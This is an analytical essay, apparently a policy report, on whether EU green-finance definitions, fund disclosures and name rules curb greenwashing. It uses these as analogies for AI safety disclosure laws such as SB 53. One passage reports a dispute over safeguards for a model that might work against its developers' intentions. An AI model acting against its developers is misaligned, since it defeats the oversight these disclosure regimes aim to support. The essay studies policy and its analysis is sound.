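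An efficient modern gas plant emits about 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, so it fails the 270-gram limit. Under the yearly limit of 550 kilograms per kilowatt of capacity, it can run at full power for about 1,570 hours (550 ÷ 0.35), or 18% of the year. Because this limit is a 20-year average, the plant can run much more in its early years if it later runs less or on cleaner fuel. Such plants can qualify only because the yearly limit is measured per kilowatt of capacity instead of per kilowatt-hour.

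*Delegated Act on EU Taxonomy of Sustainable Activities* collects staff reactions from E3G, a climate think tank that opposed the decision. Johannes Schroeten said the German government had succeeded in weakening the gas criteria. Lisa Fischer pointed out that gas already caused more emissions in Europe than coal did, and called putting gas on the same level as renewable energy "pure greenwashing". Lucie Mattera said governments and the Commission had ignored the Platform's recommendations. According to Tsvetelina Kuzmanova, institutional investors, including the EU's own investment bank, had said they would disregard the additions.

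The argument over nuclear power was different, because nuclear plants emit very little carbon. Opponents mainly cited the harm test and radioactive waste. The Commission's research centre had concluded in 2021 that nuclear power did no more harm than other ways of making electricity already on the list.

In July 2022, 328 members of Parliament voted to reject the additions and 278 voted to keep them, but rejection needed 353 votes, so the additions survived. Austria then sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed its case in September 2025.

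The two sides largely agreed on how much a gas plant emits but disagreed about what to compare it with. Gas looks good compared with coal but bad compared with a net-zero economy, and measuring emissions cannot settle which comparison is right. A similar problem arises in AI safety, where "safer than our last model" is a different standard from "safe enough to release". Whoever writes an official definition has to choose between such standards, and the gas episode suggests that those with the most at stake will pressure them.

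The decision to count gas and nuclear activities as green did less damage than it might have, because the Commission also required companies to report them separately. An investor who disagreed could subtract them from a company's green total. Investors can do this only when companies publish the separate figures as well as the total.

### Shorter reports and revised criteria

Since 2025 the EU has been making the taxonomy less demanding, first by cutting what companies must report and then by rewriting the criteria. The Commission proposed the reporting cuts in February 2025 as part of a package to simplify EU rules, and adopted them that July. According to the law firm Linklaters, they include a materiality threshold, new reporting templates and changes to the harm criteria on pollution. They entered into force on 28 January 2026, and companies can choose between two options for their reports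 on 2025, according to HSF Kramer, another law firm.

The materiality threshold lets a company skip assessing activities that together make up less than 10% of its turnover, capital spending or operating spending. EU lawmakers also agreed in December 2025 to limit compulsory sustainability and taxonomy reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450m.

WWF calculated that the 10% threshold in the Commission's draft would exempt major oil and gas companies from reporting how much of their business is aligned, according to EUbusiness. Anyone trying to catch greenwashing would lose important evidence. Suppose an oil company earns 4% of its turnover from wind farms and fills its advertisements with them. The aligned share would show how small the wind business is, but the company could leave it out under the threshold. Readers could still infer that the share is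 below 10%, though that looks better for the company than a reported 4%.

The Commission published its draft of the new criteria in March 2026. It took comments until 14 April, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission seeks feedback on revision of criteria for sustainable economic activities*. The Platform had five weeks to review the draft and sent back 280 recommendations, including 147 on the harm criteria and 114 on substantial contribution. Companies and financial institutions had told the Platform that the harm criteria were the hardest part to apply.

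The Platform's report also lists the questions its members could not agree on. One was whether dredging waterways, which the criteria excluded, should be able to qualify for the list. Some members said dredging does lasting damage, and that an official environmental assessment shows only that the harm is low enough for a permit. Others replied that ports need dredging so that offshore wind farms can be built, and that strict conditions could control the damage.

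Members were similarly split over aircraft. The Commission had proposed to postpone an efficiency requirement for new aircraft from 2027 to 2029, and a requirement to be ready for sustainable fuels from 2028 to 2030. Some members objected that this would penalise companies that had already invested to meet the original dates. They also feared it would set a precedent for easing rules when an industry moves slowly. Others wanted to go further and keep the most efficient conventional aircraft on the list after 2032, because they did not expect low-emission aircraft to operate at scale before 2040.

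Even after years of expert drafting, the members disagreed about what some of the criteria apply to, including those for something as familiar as a building. For several building and infrastructure activities, the text on adapting to climate change refers to "the activity", which could mean the finished building, the work of constructing it, or both. The Platform found that this ambiguity had led companies to apply the criteria inconsistently, so two builders with identical projects could report different aligned shares.

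The Platform says it weighed five considerations when choosing which problems to raise, including clarity, ambition and how likely the Commission was to accept a recommendation. That is sensible for advisers who had five weeks, but their published advice may therefore understate their disagreement with the Commission.

WWF told the Commission that several of the proposed changes would remove safeguards and lower thresholds without making the rules easier to use. In *Commission's attempt to 'simplify' the EU Taxonomy* (2026), WWF asked instead for an online tool that would gather each activity's requirements, data and thresholds in one place. The Platform suggested much the same. In its *Response to the review of the EU Taxonomy Climate Delegated Act* (2026), the investors' association BETTER FINANCE took a middle position, welcoming simpler criteria as long as they remained scientifically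 robust and comparable.

The Commission adopted the final versions on 26 November 2026. Business Quarter's *European Commission simplifies sustainable investment criteria* (2026) reports that, among other changes, the Commission adjusted a requirement on gypsum in construction that companies had found hard to meet. It also removed the pollution criteria for certain kinds of medicine manufacturing because it thought they did not reflect the industry's constraints. Parliament and the Council have four months to object, or six if they extend the period. The new criteria are due to apply from 1 January 2028.

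The Commission also dropped the 100-gram limit for geothermal power and the duty to calculate life-cycle emissions, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Еврокомиссия упростила критерии таксономии ЕС* (2026). It did so on the grounds that geothermal emissions are far below the limit anyway. If every plant passed, the test would indeed cost money without informing investors, but some plants fail. At Monte Amiata in Tuscany, where the underground fluid itself contains carbon dioxide, plants have emitted several hundred grams per kilowatt-hour. Without the limit, the climate test for geothermal power no longer depends on what a particular plant emits.

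### How much money followed the definition

The EU hoped the taxonomy would direct money as well as inform people. If investors value sustainability, a company that can prove it is sustainable should be able to borrow more cheaply, which should encourage more companies to try to qualify. Bruegel looked for signs of this in bonds and investment funds.

A green bond is a loan from investors that the borrower may spend only on green projects. Using data from Bloomberg, Bruegel found 2,362 outstanding green bonds that EU companies had issued since the taxonomy came in, of which Bloomberg marked 163, or 7%, as funding aligned activities. These figures show the trend:

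| Year of issue | Green bonds | Marked as aligned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 618 | 13 | 2% |
| 2022 | 547 | 56 | 10% |
| 2023 | 515 | 52 | 10% |
| 2024 | 682 | 42 | 6% |

Even 7% is on the high side, because it includes every bond that put any of its proceeds toward aligned activities. Bruegel estimates that aligned bonds make up 0.5% to 0.7% of all bonds issued by EU companies.

Utilities issued 79% of the aligned bonds, although they issued only 52% of green bonds and account for about 5% of the EU's output. These percentages exclude banks and other financial companies; including them would lower the utilities' share of aligned bonds to about 62%. Bruegel attributes this high share to utilities having fewer requirements to satisfy than manufacturers, for whom the harm test is much more complicated. More than half of the issuing utilities already had over 80% of their generating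 capacity in renewables. The taxonomy seems to have mostly labelled companies that were already green and could easily prove it.

Bruegel then looked at "Article 9" funds, the EU's category for funds with sustainable investment as their objective. Of 973 such funds, 363 committed to putting at least some money into environmentally sustainable investments. The average share of assets they promised to keep in aligned activities was only 3%, and the median was zero. Among those that committed more than half of their assets to environmental investments, the average was 5% and the median was still zero.

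A commitment is a guaranteed minimum, so it can be much lower than what a fund holds. Fund managers had good reason to be careful, because the EU required them to report on their investments before all the companies they invested in had to publish the necessary data. Aligned investments were also scarce. Bruegel examined the companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index that covers about 90% of the European stock market by value, and found that on average 10.5% of their revenue was aligned. Only 27% of the companies had any aligned revenue, and those companies averaged 21%. These figures are consistent only if the 10.5% average leaves out around half of the index, presumably the companies with no known figure. If those companies counted as zero, the average would be below 6%.

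Investors who insist on aligned activities therefore have to concentrate their money in a few industries. In 2023, when interest rates rose, a clean energy fund whose holdings were 66% aligned lost 23%, while a fund following a climate index with 17% alignment gained 21%. One bad year for renewable energy is weak evidence about long-term returns, but it shows the risk that managers were avoiding.

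The Bruegel paper discloses that one of its authors works for Algebris Investments, an asset manager subject to these rules. This affiliation matters more for the paper's recommendations than for its counts. The paper advises against basing the threshold for a "sustainable" fund label on aligned investments alone, which would probably suit asset managers. But it also recommends a stricter definition of sustainable investment for funds, which many asset managers would not welcome.

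The figures for capital spending are more favourable. The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny* (2026) reports that companies have put €1.2 trillion into aligned activities since 2021. The average aligned share of capital spending rose from 24.43% in 2023 to 25.29% in 2024 and 28.58% in 2025, according to Sustainability Online's *European Commission announces simplification of EU taxonomy criteria* (2026).

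It is hard to know how much of this the taxonomy caused. Companies might have built the same wind farms without it, since governments also subsidise renewable energy and charge for carbon emissions. Companies may also have become better at collecting the evidence. The Commission thinks difficulties with proof have kept reported shares too low, so the figure can rise without companies changing what they build. The revised criteria may have the same effect from 2028, and anyone comparing reports from before and after that date will need to allow for it.

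The average also depends on how it is calculated. Sustainability Online reports that the Netherlands has the highest national share of aligned corporate investment, at 20.2%, which is below the 28.58% average for reporting companies. The gap may arise because the average counts every company equally, however much it invests, or because the national figures include companies that do not report.

### Whether false claims became rarer

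All of these figures concern money, not the honesty of companies' claims. Bruegel's bond and fund counts measure whether the market has adopted the taxonomy, the index figures measure how much of the economy meets its definition, and the capital spending figures measure what companies report investing. A definition could attract a great deal of money without reducing false or exaggerated claims, and the reverse is also possible.

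The median commitment of zero is a poor result for directing money, but it could be a good one for honesty. Managers who expected someone to check their promises, and who could not yet get reliable data, may have promised nothing, as one would hope when a definition has consequences. The median would also be zero if managers ignored the taxonomy and made their green claims in other words. The fund data don't show which explanation is right.

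About 93% of the green bonds in Bruegel's sample had no link to the taxonomy, which suggests that issuers could easily sell bonds as green without it. Many of these bonds probably funded good projects. The EU has since created an official "EU Green Bond" label, which requires the issuer to commit at least 85% of the money to taxonomy-aligned activities. The label began to apply at the end of 2024, too late to affect most of Bruegel's data. It is also voluntary, so for now companies that can't meet its standard can still call their bonds green.

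Even the strict term can give very different impressions of the same companies. Bruegel gives the example of a portfolio split equally among four companies whose revenues are 80%, 5%, 20% and 40% aligned. If an investor buys their shares, the portfolio is 36% aligned, the average of the four. If the investor instead buys green bonds from them, and all the proceeds go to aligned projects, the portfolio is 100% aligned. Both figures are correct under the rules. A fund that held only the 5% company's green bond could report 100% alignment while lending to a business that is almost entirely outside the definition.

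An AI company could do the same by raising money for a safety project and reporting that all of it went to safety, while the rest of the company carried on as before. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring the company to report the share of its total spending that goes to safety alongside the project's share.

To find out whether the taxonomy reduces false claims, a researcher would have to collect the claims themselves. The researcher could gather environmental advertising from companies just above and just below the size at which reporting becomes compulsory, covering the periods before and after the rules applied. Reviewers who did not know which group a company belonged to would then check each claim against the facts. If exaggerated claims fell more among the companies that had to report, that would be evidence that the taxonomy helped. The new size limits make this comparison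 possible because many companies that used to report no longer have to.

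## Whether compulsory disclosure reduces inflated claims

Investment funds offer better evidence on this question than most companies, because researchers can see each month what a fund owns and how much money investors put into it. Since March 2021, the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) has required fund managers to publish how they take sustainability into account. Lawmakers hoped that investors would then compare funds and move their money to the greener ones, as assumed in premise 3.

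The SFDR sorts funds into three groups, known by the article of the law that covers each. Article 6 funds make no sustainability claim and disclose the least. Article 8 funds promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 9 funds have sustainable investment as their objective. Managers choose the group themselves. *The Effects of Regulating Greenwashing* (Allcott, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an Article 9 fund must invest only in companies its manager considers sustainable, using criteria that the manager writes and must substantiate. Article 8 is much looser and can cover both a fund that only avoids a few industries and one that chooses every share with the climate in mind.

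### How disclosure categories became quality labels

Articles 6, 8 and 9 were meant to tell managers which forms to fill in. But the numbers look like grades, and the industry soon called Article 8 funds "light green" and Article 9 funds "dark green". In 2024, the EU's three financial supervisors warned that managers had used both categories in marketing from the outset as "quality labels" for sustainability. A law meant to curb greenwashing had given funds a new way to do it, because managers chose the category themselves but "Article 8" sounded like an official judgement.

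More than half of the funds were classified under Article 8 or 9 at the launch. In late 2022, as stricter disclosure requirements approached, managers moved funds worth several hundred billion euros from Article 9 to the less demanding Article 8. Allcott and colleagues found that the funds' holdings did not materially change afterward. The downgrades suggest that many managers had been using a label they did not want to defend in detail.

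### Whether investors and managers reacted

To find out whether the labels moved money, Allcott and colleagues measured each fund's monthly flow, the new money that investors put in as a share of what the fund already held:

flow = (assets now − assets last month × (1 + return)) / assets last month

If a fund grows from €100m to €108m in a month when its investments gain 5%, €5m of the growth comes from those gains. The other €3m is new money, a flow of 3%.

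They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose Article 9 funds took in 2% a month before the SFDR and 2.3% afterwards, while Article 6 funds went from 0.5% to 0.8%. Both groups gained 0.3 points, so the estimated effect of the labels is zero. Someone who looked only at the later period would see Article 9 funds ahead by 1.5 points and might credit the law. The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law, so the researchers also plotted the gap month by month to see whether it was already changing before the law.

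The main comparison covered 13,582 funds for nine months on either side of March 2021 and controlled for each fund's past returns, age and type. Flows into Article 8 and Article 9 funds did not rise relative to Article 6 funds. Among share funds alone, Article 8 status had a faint effect, equal to 0.03 of a standard deviation. Investors barely reacted when a fund later moved up or down a category.

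Managers might still have made their portfolios greener, so Allcott and colleagues checked carbon emissions, environmental scores and a rating of carbon risk. Some measures improved, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The emissions of Article 8 portfolios fell by about 5% between November 2019, when the law was announced, and March 2021, when it took effect, although the decline seems to have begun before the announcement. The emissions of Article 9 portfolios did not change.

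One explanation is that investors learned little new from the labels. Before the SFDR started, 86% of the future Article 9 funds already had an explicit sustainability mandate, compared with 0.3% of Article 6 funds. The greener funds were also already attracting more money.

The labels were also hard to understand. In July 2024, the researchers asked 1,465 European investors to divide €1,000 among four funds without any sustainability information. The investors then repeated the task with a new set of funds after seeing one of several kinds of sustainability information. Two randomly chosen participants would have one of their choices carried out with real money. Labels in the industry's usual format raised the share going to Article 9 funds, the greenest category, by only 1.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A short, colour-coded explanation of the same labels raised it by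 10.1 points. Only 23.5% of participants had heard of the SFDR, and fewer than half of those could identify Article 9 as its greenest category.

*The Limited Effects of Regulating Greenwashing* (Smeets, 2026), which summarises a study Smeets co-wrote, concludes that disclosure can work if investors find it easy to understand. The study's experiment supports this for investors' choices, but the clearer version changed the colours, the wording and the amount of text all at once, and the participants were mostly young men. Making a label clearer also doesn't make it more truthful, and if clearer labels attract more money, false claims become more profitable unless someone also tightens the criteria or checks the funds.

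The study followed the same funds throughout its main comparison, so it missed funds that managers launched after March 2021 to sell under the new labels. The comparison also ended a year before the detailed reporting templates became compulsory, so it mostly tests the labels and not the full disclosures. Like Bruegel's counts, the study's measures of money and holdings can't show how many claims were false. The researchers note that the small change in portfolios could mean either that greenwashing had been rare or that the SFDR failed to reduce it.

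Other researchers have found larger effects. Becker, Martin and Walter (2022), in *The power of ESG transparency*, report that funds subject to the law improved their sustainability ratings and that better labels brought in more money. Emiris, Harris and Koulischer (2026), in *Regulating ESG disclosure*, used fund ownership records and also found that heavier disclosure duties attracted money. Responding to an earlier paper by the same three researchers, Allcott and colleagues write that the greener funds received more money after the SFDR but had also done so before it. It is still unclear whether the labels changed where investors put their money.

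### A study that measured greenwashing itself

Researchers at the University of Southampton tried to measure greenwashing directly. Abouarab, Mishra and Wolfe (2025), in *Does the EU sustainable finance disclosure regulation mitigate greenwashing?*, say that a fund greenwashes when it takes in money on the strength of green promises and does too little to reduce the carbon intensity of its portfolio. For each fund and quarter, they calculated

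gap = (flow − usual flow) / *s*₁ − (carbon cut − usual carbon cut) / *s*₂

The "carbon cut" is sales of carbon-heavy shares minus purchases of them. "Usual" means the fund's average over the past four quarters, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations over the same period. If a fund's inflow is two standard deviations above its usual level, the gap is 2 when its carbon cut is at its usual level and 0 when its carbon cut is also two standard deviations above. The researchers converted the gap into an index from 0 to 100, with higher values meaning more greenwashing.

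Compared with a control group, Article 9 funds fell by about 26 points on this index after the SFDR. Article 8 funds fell by less than 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the Southampton study attributes a large improvement in Article 9 funds to the law, while Allcott and colleagues found almost none.

Much of the disagreement comes from dates. Abouarab and colleagues start their "after" period in the last quarter of 2019, when the EU published the law, and their main comparison covers only a year on each side, so it ends before any fund had to disclose anything. If the law caused the improvement, managers must have acted in anticipation of the disclosure requirement. Estimates over two and three years are larger, at about 34 and 43 points, and those periods include some compulsory disclosure.

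The Southampton study also used each fund's category at the end of 2022, after the wave of downgrades. By then, managers who doubted that their fund deserved Article 9 had often moved it to Article 8, so the funds left in Article 9 were probably those with the best records. Allcott and colleagues used the categories managers first chose, which avoids this problem.

The control group is another weakness. Of its 470 funds, 370 had no SFDR category, and 265 of those were based in Australia or Switzerland. The calculation allows for permanent differences between countries, but if Australian markets behaved differently from European ones in 2020, the difference could look like an effect of the SFDR.

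Finally, the index penalizes some honest funds. A fund that already owns only low-carbon companies has little carbon left to cut, so its score can get worse whenever new investors arrive, even if everything it told them was true.

For these reasons, the Article 9 result is weak evidence that disclosure reduces greenwashing. Both studies did find that Article 8 funds changed very little. Article 8 is the larger and vaguer category, and it has most of the room for exaggeration.

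### Giving a word a minimum standard

ESMA tried a more direct approach in May 2024, with guidelines that set conditions for using certain words in fund names. Existing funds had until 21 May 2025 to meet the conditions or change their names. Names matter commercially, since funds that added an environmental, social or governance (ESG) term to theirs received 9% more inflows, and 16% more if the term was environmental, according to ESMA (2026).

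| Words in the name | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| "Transition", social or governance terms | At least 80% of investments serve the fund's stated goals; no controversial weapons, tobacco or companies that violate international conduct standards |
| Environmental terms (including "ESG") and "impact" | The same, and no companies above set limits for fossil fuel revenue |
| "Sustainable" and similar terms | The same as for environmental terms, and at least 50% in sustainable investments |

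A fund with an environmental term in its name can't hold a company that gets 1% or more of its revenue from coal, 10% or more from oil, 50% or more from gas, or 50% or more from electricity that emits more than 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Anyone with a list of the fund's holdings and the companies' revenues can check whether the fund meets these limits.

The rules still leave some room for judgement. ESMA doesn't publish a list of banned companies, so managers compile or buy their own, and the lists can differ. What counts as a "sustainable investment" also depends partly on the manager. National regulators can add to the rules. Morningstar, an investment research company, reports that Sweden requires 80% in sustainable investments and Denmark 85%, where ESMA requires 50%.

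ESMA (2025) collected notices about the guidelines that the 25 largest EU fund managers had sent to shareholders, covering 924 funds. Of these, 600 changed their names and 530 changed their investment policies, mostly by adding exclusions. Some did both. Among the funds that changed their names, 61% dropped every ESG term and another 21% switched to one with easier conditions, for example from "Sustainable" to "ESG".

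The funds that would have had to sell the most holdings were the most likely to change their names instead. ESMA estimates that each extra percentage point of a portfolio in banned fossil fuel companies raised the chance of a name change by about two percentage points. Renaming alone cut the banned holdings of funds with environmental or sustainability terms in their names from €17.4bn to €5.9bn.

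Funds that kept their ESG terms also cut their holdings in banned companies by more than 40%, or roughly €5bn, while funds that dropped the terms sold about €0.5bn. ESMA acknowledges that part of the drop happened because investors were withdrawing money from the funds that kept the terms, and that the selling seems to have begun before the final guidelines.

Campaigners at Urgewald (2026) read similar figures as a failure. They counted 604 funds that changed their names and so avoided selling €11.4bn of fossil fuel investments, while funds sold only €3.3bn. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because ESMA used Urgewald's lists of fossil fuel companies, but in both, renaming had more effect than selling.

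Whether the guidelines succeeded depends on their aim. They did fairly little to move money out of fossil fuels, but they worked much better than the SFDR categories at stopping funds from calling themselves "sustainable" while holding coal companies, since a fund that drops the word has stopped making the claim.

However, almost half of the funds that dropped all ESG terms replaced them with "Screened", "Select", "Scored", "Advanced" or "Committed", which have no conditions attached. An investor may well think "Screened" means much the same as "ESG". InfluenceMap's *EU Fund Names Shift After Implementation of Climate Criteria* also found that the number of funds with "transition" names grew by 10% between June 2024 and May 2025, while "ESG" and "Sustainable" names each fell by more than a quarter. Transition funds can hold fossil fuel companies. A regulator who sets a standard for one word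 therefore has to keep monitoring the use of similar words, as ESMA has said it will.

### The SFDR's replacement

The EU is now applying the same idea to the fund categories. In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing Articles 8 and 9 with three voluntary categories called Sustainable, Transition and ESG Basics (the law firm Proskauer, *SFDR 2.0*, 2026). Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 19 November 2026 (European Commission, *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products*, 2026). Investment Week's *‘Clear categorisation system’ hailed as EU agrees on provisional SFDR changes* (2026) describes the deal as provisional and the negotiations as protracted.

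At least 70% of a fund's investments will have to match the strategy of its category. The rules will apply two years after the EU publishes them in its official journal, according to the Turkish news site Haberler's *AB, finansal ürünler için üç sürdürülebilirlik kategorisinde anlaştı* (2026). Articles 8 and 9 will therefore continue to apply until at least the end of 2028.

The new names should be easier to understand, but how useful a percentage is depends on what counts towards it. In September 2026, the sustainable finance association Eurosif criticised a parliamentary committee's negotiating position (Eurosif, 2026). Under that text, a company expanding its fossil fuel business could still qualify for a Transition fund if it put at least 20% of its capital spending into taxonomy-aligned activities, spent more on those than on fossil fuel expansion, and had a plan to cut its emissions.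 Eurosif also objected that neither the committee nor the Council had applied the "do no significant harm" rule to the Sustainable category. Both wanted to let funds for professional investors opt out altogether, though the committee would have barred those funds from using sustainability terms in their names and marketing.

### What AI developers must publish

Three sets of rules now require or encourage AI developers to disclose how they handle the most serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500m. Each must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, which results would trigger safeguards, how it protects its models from theft and whether it uses outside assessors. A risk counts as catastrophic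 if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage.

When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the role outsiders played in them. It must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

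SB 53 also requires the company to follow its own framework and prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1m per violation.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it close to SB 53. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for later ones.

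The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most powerful models promise to write a safety framework and a report on each model. These documents go mainly to the Commission's AI Office, and companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for such models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

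For a company with $10bn in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is 0.01% of a year's revenue, while the EU maximum is 3%. In the earlier arithmetic, a small *F* can deter a false claim only if the company loses very little by telling the truth. SB 53 may deter more by raising *q* than through its fines, since it also protects employees who report dangers. Publicity could also cost a company more than the fine.

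### The first dispute under SB 53

In an early attempt to use SB 53, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The watchdog argued that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards in case the model worked against its developers' intentions, and that the company had not implemented them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

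The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project couldn't take the matter to court itself, because only the attorney general can enforce these penalties. New York's law has not taken effect and the EU's fining powers are four months old, so there is very little enforcement to judge these rules by.

Disclosure was still useful in this dispute, because without a published framework outsiders would have had nothing to compare with the release. But the company had written the disputed sentence itself, and it relied on the sentence's ambiguity in its defence. A developer that wants to avoid liability under SB 53 can write a vaguer framework, much as a fund manager could choose Article 8. ESMA's fund-name rules make this harder because a regulator set the threshold.

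### Whether developers are becoming more open

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a Stanford-led research group, gives the best overall picture of how much AI developers disclose. It scores each company out of 100 on matters such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use its models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

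Part of the fall comes from changes in the index, which now has harder questions and includes new companies, among them xAI and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba. These changes can't explain the whole fall, because some companies that had taken part before also disclosed less. Meta, for example, scored much lower than in 2024. Developers were least open about their training data and computing power, and about what happens after people start using their models.

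The 2025 scores mostly predate the new laws, so they can't show whether compulsory disclosure works. SB 53 would improve only some of the scores, because it focuses on catastrophic risk and does not require a company to describe its training data. The index also gives points for publishing information whether or not it is true, so a company could score well and still exaggerate.

### Which AI disclosures a reader could check

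The SFDR studies suggest judging a disclosure by whether it gives readers new information and whether they can understand it. AI disclosures give readers more new information than fund labels do. Investors could already guess that a fund with a sustainability mandate was fairly green, but nobody outside an AI laboratory can guess the results of its internal tests for biological weapons knowledge. The SFDR's failure to change where people invest therefore only partly indicates what AI disclosure will do.

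Understanding is harder, and even expert readers need something definite to compare with the facts. The things AI companies publish vary a great deal in this respect:

| What the company publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| A judgement that the remaining risk is "acceptable" | Very little, if the company also chose what counts as acceptable |
| A statement that the framework takes account of international standards | Very little, unless it names the standard and the parts it follows |
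| A promise that a given test result will trigger a given safeguard | Compare the result with the release, if the wording is precise |
| A statement that a named outside group tested the model before release | Ask the group when it had access and to which version |
| A score on a public benchmark | Rerun the benchmark, if the model is still available |
| A changed safety framework | Compare it with the old version and see what the company removed |

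The first two are the closest to Article 8. They disclose that a company considers safety in some way, which almost any developer could truthfully claim. Publishing more such statements won't settle arguments about who is safest, and ESG raters tend to disagree more about companies that disclose more. Consumer-protection law covers false safety claims more broadly than SB 53 does, but a prosecutor still needs a claim specific enough to be false.

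A regulator could make some of the vaguer claims checkable by copying the fund-name rules. It might, for example, let a company call a model "independently tested" only if an outside group had at least four weeks' access to the released version and was free to publish its findings. Meeting this rule wouldn't prove that the model was safe, and some companies would switch to "externally reviewed". The regulator would then have to cover that phrase too, and ESMA may yet have to do the same with "Screened".

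## Why raters of the same company disagree

Many investors never read sustainability disclosures. They rely on ESG ratings, for which a private firm reads the disclosures and scores the company's environmental, social and governance performance. AI developers now get similar scores for safety. Such ratings could expose inflated claims, but only if raters of the same company reach similar conclusions. Otherwise, the company can advertise its most favorable rating.

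*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) measured how much six well-known raters disagreed and why. All six (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) rated 924 of the same companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99.

With correlations this low, another rater could score a company in Sustainalytics' top tenth below average. The raters agreed most about the environment, with an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.42 for social matters and 0.30 for governance.

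Credit raters all estimate the same thing, the chance that a borrower will default, and they work from accounts that follow long-established standards. ESG raters, by contrast, have to decide for themselves what good performance means, and companies have a lot of freedom over what they report. Raters of AI safety face both problems and, at least for the most serious risks, also have no frequent event like a default to show which of them was right.

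### Splitting a disagreement into three parts

Two raters can disagree about a company because they differ in scope, measurement or weight. They differ in scope when one counts something the other ignores, such as lobbying. They differ in measurement when they assess the same thing in different ways. One may judge labour practices by how many workers leave, for instance, and the other by how many sue. They differ in weight when the same item matters more in one rater's final score than in the other's.

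Berg and colleagues separated the three in four steps:

1. They sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water or corruption. They created a category whenever at least two raters measured the same thing. An indicator that only one rater used stayed on its own.
2. For each company, they averaged a rater's indicators within each category to get a category score.
3. They used regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced each rater's published ratings from its category scores. The estimated weights accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the ratings.
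4. They split the gap between each pair of ratings into scope, measurement and weight.

An invented company, scored by two raters in three categories, illustrates the last step. A score of zero is average, and rater B does not cover lobbying.

| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight | Common weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Labour | 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
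| Lobbying | 1 | 0.2 | – | – | – |

A's rating is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.5. B's is 1 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.7 = −0.4. The gap is 1.9.

The scope part comes from the category that only A covers, and is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The measurement part uses the same weights for both raters, so any gap left must come from their scores. This example averages A's and B's weights, whereas the study estimated common weights with a joint regression. The measurement part is (2 − 1) × 0.4 + (1 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.4. The remaining 0.3 is the weight part.

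If a regulator made A and B use the same categories and the common weights, the gap would shrink from 1.9 to 1.4. The raters would still disagree about how the company treats its workers and how much it pollutes.

To summarise many companies at once, the study divided each part's covariance with the total gap by the variance of that gap. The three resulting shares add up to 100%. A share can be negative when one part tends to cancel out another.

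### Mostly a disagreement about measurement

Averaged over all 15 pairs of raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The pairs differed a good deal:

| Raters compared | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
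| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Average of the 10 pairs without MSCI | 23% | 67% | 10% |

MSCI owns KLD, so the two probably worked from much the same data and differed mainly in what they counted. MSCI also raises the overall scope figure because it is the only rater that scores each company's exposure to an issue in addition to how well the company handles it. Without MSCI, measurement accounts for two-thirds of the divergence.

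Some of the measurement disagreements concern simple facts. Anyone can look up whether the same person is both chair and chief executive of a listed company, yet the raters' scores on this correlated at only 0.59. Their scores on water had an average correlation of 0.36. On lobbying, Sustainalytics' and Moody's ESG's scores correlated negatively, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

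The exact split depends on the method. When Berg and colleagues used a coarser list of 26 categories, measurement's share rose to 60%. When they used a different regression technique, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight contributed little in every version.

Whether a disagreement counts as scope or measurement also depends on how narrow the categories are. If "labour practices" is one category, then staff turnover and lawsuits are two ways of measuring it. If each has its own category, the same disagreement becomes one of scope. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that if they had matched only identical indicators, the raters would have had nothing in common and scope would have explained all of the disagreement.

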